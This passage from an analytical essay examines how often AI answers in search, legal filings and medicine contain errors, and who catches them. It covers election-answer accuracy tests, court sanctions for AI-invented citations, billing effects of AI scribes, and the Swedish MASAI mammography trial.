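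| Out of 100 answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links fully support it | 54 | 40 |
| Correct, but the links do not fully support it | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

A user who rejected every answer without full support would therefore have discarded 51 correct answers in February to avoid at most 9 wrong ones. For about half of all answers, the user can't tell from the quick check whether the answer is correct and has to search again.

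Google replied that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. The benchmark's questions are not a sample of what people type into Google. Search Engine Land's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour assumes that every search gets an AI answer. If 18% do, as in Pew's data, the same error rate would produce about 9 million wrong answers an hour, and fewer if everyday questions are easier than the benchmark's.

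Sometimes the source supports the answer and both are wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Errors often came from websites that the chatbots cited, so a voter who opened those links would have found the same mistakes. These sites also appeared to contain AI-written material.

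Links are least useful against omissions, because a reader can confirm what an answer says by checking its source and still not learn what the answer leaves out. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, counts omissions separately in 2,400 answers from six models, covering ten US states. Of the answers to general questions in English, 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Typical omissions were a key deadline or one of the ways to prove one's identity.

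AI answers can become much more accurate and still leave out information. States United's *AI and Elections* examines how ChatGPT and Google's AI answer voters' questions. According to CyberScoop, the error rates of both fell to zero in follow-up tests in three states in 2026, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. Voters can't tell from such a list alone that a name is missing.

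### Why tests of news answers give higher error rates

Journalists have found more errors in answers about the news than Oumi found in answers to short factual questions. The largest comparison across countries is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, in 20% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the part of the test that repeated it.

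In a 2026 test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

That is about four times Oumi's 9%, but the two results may be closer than they look, because the answer to a short factual question has one fact to get right and an answer about the news has many. If each fact is right 91% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with five facts contains an error about 38% of the time. The longer answer is also harder to check, since one linked page rarely covers all five facts.

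### An example: when and how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what voters ask. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

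In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. This is close to ISD's 12%, although the two tests used different questions. Gardner estimates that 5.9% of the answers, fewer than half of those with errors, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day.

Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. These results come from one month and one set of questions, and companies change such products often, so the figures are a poor guide to which product is best today. But they show that a voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer can depend heavily on which product they use, which most people choose for other reasons.

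Suppose a voter can check an answer in two minutes on the state's website, and that this catches nine misleading answers out of ten. The check then prevents a mistake 5.3% of the time (5.9% × 0.9). By the earlier decision rule, checking is worthwhile if the voter would give up more than about 38 minutes (2 ÷ 0.053) to avoid being misled. Anyone who cares about voting would surely give up more than that to avoid losing the chance to vote. Nobody seems to have measured how many voters check.

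Whether the voter discovers the error depends on its direction. A voter who arrives a day late finds out at once, but too late to vote. This error resembles undertreatment. A voter whom the chatbot told to bring a document that the state doesn't require will bring it, vote, and never learn that it was unnecessary, which resembles overtreatment.

For Spanish speakers, the main problem was instead the lack of an answer. In 32% of cases they got a refusal, an error message or nothing at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. This is worse service, but at least the voter knows the question is still open. Checking answers is also harder for them, because only 15% of the links to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

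### When skipping the check makes sense

Most searches matter much less than voting. If a wrong answer about an actor's age is as bad as losing five minutes, and 9% of answers are wrong, even a perfect check is worth only 27 seconds of the user's time. Opening a page and finding the right line may well take longer. The answer is usually free, so an AI that is right nine times out of ten is worth using unchecked for questions like this.

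Search is very widely used, but people rarely click through to check the answers. For much of what they search for, an error would do little harm, and under the decision rule people should then skip even an easy check. The low click rate therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that easy checks bring both adoption and continued checking. To test the prediction, we would need to know whether people check more when more is at stake, and Pew's published results don't sort searches by how much harm an error would do.

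Habit could make people check too little in the cases that matter. Someone who has accepted hundreds of answers about actors and train times without trouble may also accept a registration deadline without checking it. The product encourages this by presenting both kinds of answer in the same format.

### Were ordinary search results any better?

People also got wrong answers from search before AI wrote the answers. Ordinary results include old pages with last year's deadline, badly informed forum posts and misleading headlines. Even without an AI Overview, the people in Pew's data clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, so most of them were not comparing sources either. If people used to get a wrong date from a results page more than 9% of the time, an AI that is wrong 9% of the time is an improvement.

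The accuracy tests above don't settle this comparison, because they grade AI answers against the truth and not against what the same person would have found alone. Evidence on what people end up knowing is more reassuring. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that about one in eight British voters consulted chatbots around the 2024 general election, and finds little evidence that chatbots make people less informed. But the study covers a period before AI answers reached a billion people, and its findings about the main political issues may not hold for details such as a registration deadline.

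Ordinary search results help a reader who wants to check an answer, because they show several sources side by side. If two sources give different deadlines, the reader can see that one may be wrong. An AI answer that gives only one deadline removes that warning, unless it mentions that the sources disagree.

### Why a bad answer costs the provider so little

A search provider loses very little when it gives a wrong answer, because users seldom notice, whereas a garage that botches a repair may lose the customer. If 9% of answers are wrong and users notice one error in ten, they see a mistake in fewer than one answer in a hundred. Those who do notice have paid nothing, so they can only stop using the service, which is awkward when the AI answer is part of a search engine they use for everything else.

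Google earns its money from advertising beside the search results. Xinhua reports that search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12% higher than a year earlier, and that queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. This shows that people like the service enough to keep using it, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since people also returned to the emission inspectors who passed their cars.

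Providers have nevertheless made their answers more accurate, according to the Oumi, BBC and States United tests. Part of the reason may be competition for users, and part may be that newsrooms and nonprofits notice errors that individual users cannot and publish the error rates. Between October and February, Google's answers became more accurate, but fewer of them were supported by their links. Google may have put accuracy first because a screenshot of a wrong answer can embarrass it, whereas hardly anyone opens the links. But the new model may simply have behaved differently, and one comparison of two models is not enough to tell.

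## Law: why do false citations and weak arguments get through?

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a search engine may never find out, but a lawyer who files a bad brief has an opponent with good reason to look for mistakes. How much this helps depends on the mistake. If the brief cites a court decision that does not exist, the opponent can find out in minutes and will want to tell the judge. But the opponent benefits from staying quiet if the brief leaves out the client's best argument.

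Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists the mistakes AI makes in legal work and what can catch them. The last column below is an inference from the opponent's interests, not part of Hicks's list.

| Mistake in the brief | What catches it | Does the opponent gain by exposing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a case that does not exist | A free lookup tool | Yes |
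| Cites a real case for a point it does not support | A careful read of the case | Yes |
| Relies on a decision that a court has since set aside | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a decision | Yes |
| Drops a strong argument or concedes too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No |

The client is unlikely to notice the last mistake either, because the court explains in its judgment why it rejected the arguments it heard but doesn't say whether a better argument would have won.

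### The false citations that courts have found

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer filed material written by ChatGPT. The High Court summarises the case in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English ruling on the subject. Neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find seven of the cases cited. When the judge ordered the lawyer to produce them, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of trying to find them. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty.

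Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by an AI. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

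In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment (median $3,000).

The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. But the database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of them must date from earlier quarters, so the recent figures will probably rise as more decisions come to light.

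Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. We can't tell from the database whether he is right, because it includes only errors that a court discussed. A dispute can settle before anyone looks up the citations, and nobody knows how many filings went unchallenged.

### What the courts did about them

The High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during a review, when the statute only allows it to. The council's solicitor found both errors. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully.

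The second case was a claim for £89.4 million. The client had done legal research with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the documents.

The court ruled that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else did the research. It also concluded that professional guidance was not enough on its own, though there was already plenty of it. Later events support that conclusion. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, says The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search.

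American courts imposed some much heavier penalties in 2026. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay about $110,000 in sanctions and costs, which may be a record (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). In June, a federal appeals court suspended for six months two California immigration lawyers who had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers (Law360, *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*). The Board of Immigration Appeals then barred one of them from the immigration courts for the same period (*Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, 2026). In November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

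Dishonesty after the false citations were discovered often made the penalty worse. The appeals court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the immigration lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised. In the Oregon case, someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up.

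### Why do lawyers skip a check that takes minutes?

Many of these lawyers assumed that somebody else had checked the citations. The law centre that hired the trainee barrister did not routinely check barristers' citations, and its staff had not considered that a barrister might rely on cases that don't exist. The solicitor in the £89.4 million claim trusted his client, and the immigration lawyers trusted their brief writers.

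Lack of time makes such trust more tempting. The law centre was an overstretched charity with many cases. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a faulty brief from his co-counsel at the last minute. The judge found that the local lawyer and two others had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

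A lawyer may also think the risk is too small to justify checking citations. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, each takes a minute to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so the check costs $100. If the lawyer believes that one brief in 50 contains an invented case, and that the court would notice half of these, the median payment of $3,000 implies an expected fine of $30 per brief. A lawyer who considers only the fine will skip the check. But if one brief in ten actually contains an invented case, the expected fine is $150, and skipping the check is a mistake. A lawyer who would also lose $50,000 of future business if caught should check even at the lower rate, because the expected loss is then $530.

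These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the typical fine is a weak deterrent and that damage to a lawyer's reputation matters more. The effect of that damage is also limited, though. Charlotin told AFP that a client with a sound case may still win even if the lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

Much of the loss from false citations falls on people other than the lawyer who filed them. The opponent pays lawyers to search for cases that do not exist, and the court loses time. Sometimes the client suffers most. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction for false citations, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer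 for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who appealed a client's murder conviction with a filing that contained police testimony ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer paid a fine, but a client appealing a murder conviction has far more to lose.

The same problem exists outside law. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research on service workers who did not check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

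### What gets through when nobody opposes it

Courts rarely see how many errors an opponent would have caught. Debt collection cases give some idea, because many defendants never respond and the court can then rule for the creditor by default. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had already granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the creditor should have received less, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

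The audit shows that overworked courts are a poor substitute for an opponent. It did not test AI-written claims, so it provides little evidence of how often AI makes such errors. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents, reviewers made up to 62% fewer errors on the parts of the review that required the most searching.

Weak arguments get through even when there is an opponent. The lawyer who wrote a weak argument does not want to admit the mistake. Only another lawyer working for the same client has a reason to look for it, and the client would have to pay for that review.

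### How good is AI at legal work?

Tests can reveal some errors that clients and opponents do not. An early Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools sold to lawyers, which search legal databases before they answer. These tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The study counted as hallucinations both false answers and answers that cited real sources for claims the sources did not support. Searching a database first makes invented cases less likely, but a model can still misread a real one.

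Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem persists. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with false citations from a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a product of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. Vaquill reports that the court said the risk remained even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

Newer tests use longer tasks. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, wrote the instructions for its Legal Agent Benchmark as requests from a partner to a junior lawyer. The benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in May 2026.

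The low pass rate makes the models look worse than they were, because a model had to meet every grading criterion to pass a task. The experts wrote about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 9% of the tasks. A junior lawyer might well miss one point in 60 too, and newer models have come out since. But the low pass rate means a supervising lawyer would still have had to find what was missing, which is the expensive part of the check.

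Harvey also tested AI-written court briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citation check would have missed most of these errors, because the cases were real and the errors looked like ordinary legal writing.

Even an expert's checklist can miss such problems. Thomson Reuters (2026) introduced a test called CoCoBench in August, in which one task gives the AI only an antitrust complaint against a client. The AI must pick out the important facts, research the law, judge which defences might work and write the client a memo. Thomson Reuters argues that a score based only on yes-or-no criteria can hide failures that an experienced lawyer would notice. The company sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument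 is plausible because a memo can mention all the right defences and still recommend the wrong one.

None of this shows that lawyers argue better than AI. In the contract-drafting benchmark described earlier, the best AI tool produced a reliable first draft more often than the human lawyers did.

### Why lawyers use it anyway

Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to an industry survey that Hicks cites. In another survey, 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures cover any use, from asking for a summary to filing a brief that AI wrote. Still, they show that people in law are adopting AI before weak arguments have become easy to find.

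How lawyers charge probably affects how they use AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns less if AI halves the time a task takes, unless other work fills the day, but can usually bill for the time spent checking. A lawyer on a fixed fee keeps the time saved but isn't paid extra for checking. Hourly billing should therefore slow adoption and encourage checking, while fixed fees should do the opposite. In-house lawyers are salaried, and their employer gains from faster work and suffers from bad contracts, so they have a reason to adopt AI and review its output, at least where a mistake would come to light while they still work there.

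These are predictions from the theory, and Charlotin's database does not record how the lawyers charged. There is some indirect evidence that lawyers have used the time they save to write more. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. When both sides had lawyers, the number of entries in the court's record during a case's first 180 days rose from 18.2 before capable AI to 22.5 in mid-2025. Some of the extra filings may have helped the clients, but under hourly billing some could also be overtreatment. If one side files more, the other has to respond, so both clients may pay more without either gaining an advantage.

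### People without lawyers

For about two decades, people representing themselves accounted for around 11% of the federal civil cases Shah and Levy studied, which exclude those brought by prisoners. By the 2025 fiscal year, the share had reached 16.8%. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more people sued without a lawyer. Cases with lawyers did not decline, which suggests that most of the additional plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued. The increase was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is explaining the facts clearly, and almost absent in patent and securities cases.

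The timing suggests that AI caused the increase, although Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved it. They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, some written by lawyers. It flagged 18% of those from early 2026 and only one of the 800 from before 2023. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The single false alarm in 800 answers much of the first objection, and the second implies that the true share is higher than 18%.

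The exact share of court complaints drafted with AI is still uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

It is unclear whether AI helped these people. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, outright wins stayed below 1%. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter, and dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. A settlement can be worth a lot or almost nothing. Each plaintiff who loses has spent time and usually a $405 filing fee.

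The mix of outcomes hardly changed, even though one would expect the additional claims to be weaker than those people had brought without AI. Perhaps AI made weak claims more persuasive, or many people with reasonable claims had previously been unable to write them down. For someone who cannot afford a good lawyer, it is fairer to compare using a chatbot with writing the complaint alone or giving up than with hiring one. By that comparison, AI probably helps many people to be heard, though there is little evidence in the outcomes that it helps them win.

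AI is much less useful for checking its own output. In one case in Charlotin's database, an Indiana plaintiff who had cited an invented case got the court's permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more hallucinations.

### Law firms built around AI

A court cannot suspend a chatbot as it can a lawyer, because a chatbot has no licence. Regulators can still keep a lawyer answerable by licensing firms that do most of their work with AI. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised one such firm, Garfield AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, where hiring a conventional lawyer could easily cost more than the debt.

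The regulator approved a system with narrow limits. The AI does not propose case law, which removes the most obvious source of invented cases. Simple debt claims seldom need case law anyway. The AI takes each step only if the client approves. Named solicitors remain responsible for the firm's work, and the firm must carry insurance.

A client can reliably check only some parts of a claim before approving it. A plumber knows whether a customer owes £900 and when the invoice was due, but may not know whether the claim names the right company or asks for the right amount of interest. Normally the debtor points out such errors. If the debtor never replies, as often happens in debt cases, only the firm and the court can find them.

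## Medicine: where is AI used, and who finds its errors?

A debtor who receives a faulty claim has a reason to read it closely, but medical records rarely have such a reader. Doctor and patient both want the treatment to work, and neither is looking for mistakes in what an AI wrote or recommended. How soon someone finds a mistake depends largely on the AI's task.

| Task | A typical error | How it may come to light |
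|---|---|---|
| Writing up a visit | The note leaves out a symptom | The doctor rereads the note that day, or a lawyer does years later |
| Reading a scan | The AI misses a tumour | The patient develops symptoms, or the next scan shows it |
| Diagnosis | The AI suggests the wrong disease | The patient doesn't get better |
| Renewing a prescription | The AI renews a drug that no longer suits the patient | A side effect, if somebody links it to the drug |
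| Advising patients | A chatbot tells someone to wait who needs care | The patient gets worse, but no professional knows about the advice |

All of these errors leave the patient with too little care or the wrong care. Errors that lead to too much care are harder to find, because the patient usually recovers.

### Why recovery proves so little

Most sore throats clear up within a week or so, with or without antibiotics. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients would recover from an illness untreated, and a drug raises that to 92. If a doctor prescribes it to 100 patients, 92 will recover, but the drug helped only two of them, and nobody can tell which two. The other eight will stay ill even though they also got the right drug.

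An AI would have an excellent record of recoveries whether it recommended this drug or a sugar pill to everyone. To tell which recommendation is better, researchers have to compare similar patients who did and did not get the drug. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between recovery rates of 90% and 92%. No patient, and hardly any doctor, sees enough cases to detect that difference from experience.

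### AI that writes the notes

AI "scribes" record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note for the medical record. According to *Beyond human ears*, more than 7,000 doctors at one large health system used them in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months. In a survey cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

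A doctor who has just seen the patient can check an AI scribe's note more easily than anyone else. But checking uses up some of the time the scribe saves, which was about two minutes per appointment in one study that GAO cites. Wong (2026) reports in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* that the notes also get longer. Reading a longer note carefully could easily take those two minutes, so a busy doctor has a reason to skim it and sign.

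Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that AI scribes' mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Doctors sign every note, and lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read the notes closely, according to Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*. But these readers may have nothing to compare the notes with. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy and points out that some tools may not keep the recordings. If "no chest pain" appears in a note and the recording is gone, a reader can check it only against the patient's memory.

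### Do AI notes raise the bill?

American insurers pay for office visits by level, from 1 to 5, and pay more for hospital stays with complications. A fuller note can justify a higher level. The higher bill is correct if the doctor did work that used to go unrecorded, but it is an overcharge if the note makes a simple visit look complex. The insurer cannot tell which has happened, and usually the patient cannot either.

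The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, brought insurers, hospitals and AI developers together in January 2026. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes that AI is increasing the intensity of billing. The institute's director, quoted by Advisory Board (2026), described all sides as agreeing on this in private. Estimates of the size of the effect differ widely:

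- At the University of California, San Francisco, doctors who adopted a scribe billed about $3,044 more a year, according to Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*.
- A study of several health systems found $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year, HIT Consultant (2026) reports.
- A report on results from the scribe company Suki, which the Peterson Health Technology Institute cites, gives $1,004 a month for one health system, or about $12,000 a year.

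The San Francisco study compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 other doctors over time. Adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week, and each visit brought in only slightly more. Based on the study's totals, higher billing per visit seems to explain at most a quarter of the extra revenue, and additional visits the rest. Insurers didn't reject the adopters' claims more often. But Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher billing was accurate, and the doctors chose for themselves whether to use a scribe.

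At six health systems that had adopted AI scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*. Trilliant Health favours an innocent explanation, arguing that fraud on this scale would need a conspiracy among unrelated organisations. But many hospitals could buy software that leans towards higher codes without conspiring. A commentary from December 2025, *Policy brief*, notes that vendors now market scribes partly as a way to increase revenue. The study is also weak evidence that AI caused the rise, because it had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and scribes spread mainly towards the end of the period.

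Insurers point to a rise in diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% of maternity stays in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis stayed at about 8%. The increase up to that level may only have corrected incomplete records, but the fastest-growing hospitals then rose well above it. At one hospital system, where the share reached 23.5%, an insurer's audit found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria.

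That hospital system was an extreme case, and the auditor was the company paying the bills. The analysis links the increase to AI only by its timing. The Blue Cross association still estimated that AI billing tools had added about $942 million in costs over two years (Healthcare Dive, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026). One of its officials conceded that some of the coding may be correct but thought overcharging was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

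The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients are older and sicker, and that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. It adds that insurers themselves exaggerate how ill their members are when the government pays them more for sicker members. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why anaemia codes tripled in some hospitals and hardly changed in others.

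Even accurate records can raise spending, because insurers and hospitals agreed on prices when doctors left things out of their records. Some insurers now automatically pay less for visits billed at high levels. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that these cuts also reduce payments to small and rural practices that never used AI. A recording would show what happened in the visit, providing the verifiability that the theory requires. Trilliant Health assumes that insurers could audit claims this way, but they can do so only where the vendor keeps the recordings.

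### AI that reads mammograms

Researchers can measure the quality of breast screening even though no patient can judge it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one supported by AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the women noticed no difference.

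*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one was due or within two years.

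| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings, with almost no extra false alarms. Interval cancers matter most for finding hidden errors, since they include the tumours that readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if its interval cancer rate was clearly no more than 20% above the rate with standard screening. It was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. So AI passed, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers.

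A single clinic could not have learned this from its own experience. If it screens 5,000 women, it can expect about eight interval cancers with AI and nine without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An individual woman learns even less. Only about one in 630 of the women whom the AI group's radiologists sent home had an interval cancer, and a tumour that appears a year later may not have been visible when she was screened. Each reading therefore remains a credence good, even though the trial shows that the method is good on average.

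### Does AI find too much?

The extra cancers might include some that didn't need treatment. The two groups were almost the same size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet counting interval cancers, doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Unless the gap is partly chance, the standard group has about 65 undetected cancers. Some will turn up later, when they may be harder to treat. Others may grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, in which case women in the AI group with similar cancers were treated needlessly. A woman who has had such a cancer removed will probably believe that screening saved her life.

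In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel counts the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI also found more of the earliest cancers, which had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue (68 compared with 45), but no more of the lowest-grade ones. These results are encouraging, but Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were dangerous ones found early. If they were, more such cancers should appear in the standard group over time.

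In bowel examinations, AI helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. The gain was mainly in growths smaller than a centimetre, and the trial did not measure how many patients later got cancer.

Dentists face the same question with tooth decay. In a 2021 trial by Mertens and colleagues, 22 dentists read x-rays with and without AI. With AI, they found more lesions in the enamel, but not more of the deeper ones, and proposed more invasive treatment. The test patient in Zurich had an enamel lesion that needed no filling. AI that finds such lesions is useful to a dentist who only monitors them, but a dentist with too few appointments could use the AI's image to persuade a patient to have an unnecessary filling.

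### Has AI replaced radiologists?

In the AI group of the Swedish trial, radiologists still read nearly every mammogram, but they averaged 1.15 readings per woman instead of two. AI therefore replaced most second readings but not the radiologist. Lund University reports that breast radiologists are in short supply and that many Swedish regions have started using AI this way.

Radiologists also remain in demand in the United States. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. That year, training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and vacancy rates were higher than ever. Doctors may order more scans if AI makes them cheaper to read, and radiologists also do other work. These figures are more than a year old and predate the latest models, so they do not rule out a later decline.

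### Diagnosis: when doctors ignore good advice

A diagnosis from a conversation and a set of test results is harder to check than a marked spot on an image. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI help with this kind of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 on written cases scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

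The doctors apparently had a better answer available and often did not use it, perhaps because they could not tell that it was better. In other studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors made the opposite mistake and followed AI suggestions that were wrong. Both mistakes are to be expected if AI advice is partly a credence good even for experts. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors have had time to learn how to use such tools, so the result may not hold today.

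Poor advice can also go unnoticed across a whole hospital. Sánchez describes a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the right one as riskier 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hospital staff could notice single warnings that made no sense, but not that the warnings were poor overall.

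### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI that diagnoses this damage from photographs without a specialist reading them. The agency based its decision on a trial of 900 people with diabetes, in which the AI detected the damage in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, according to Sánchez.

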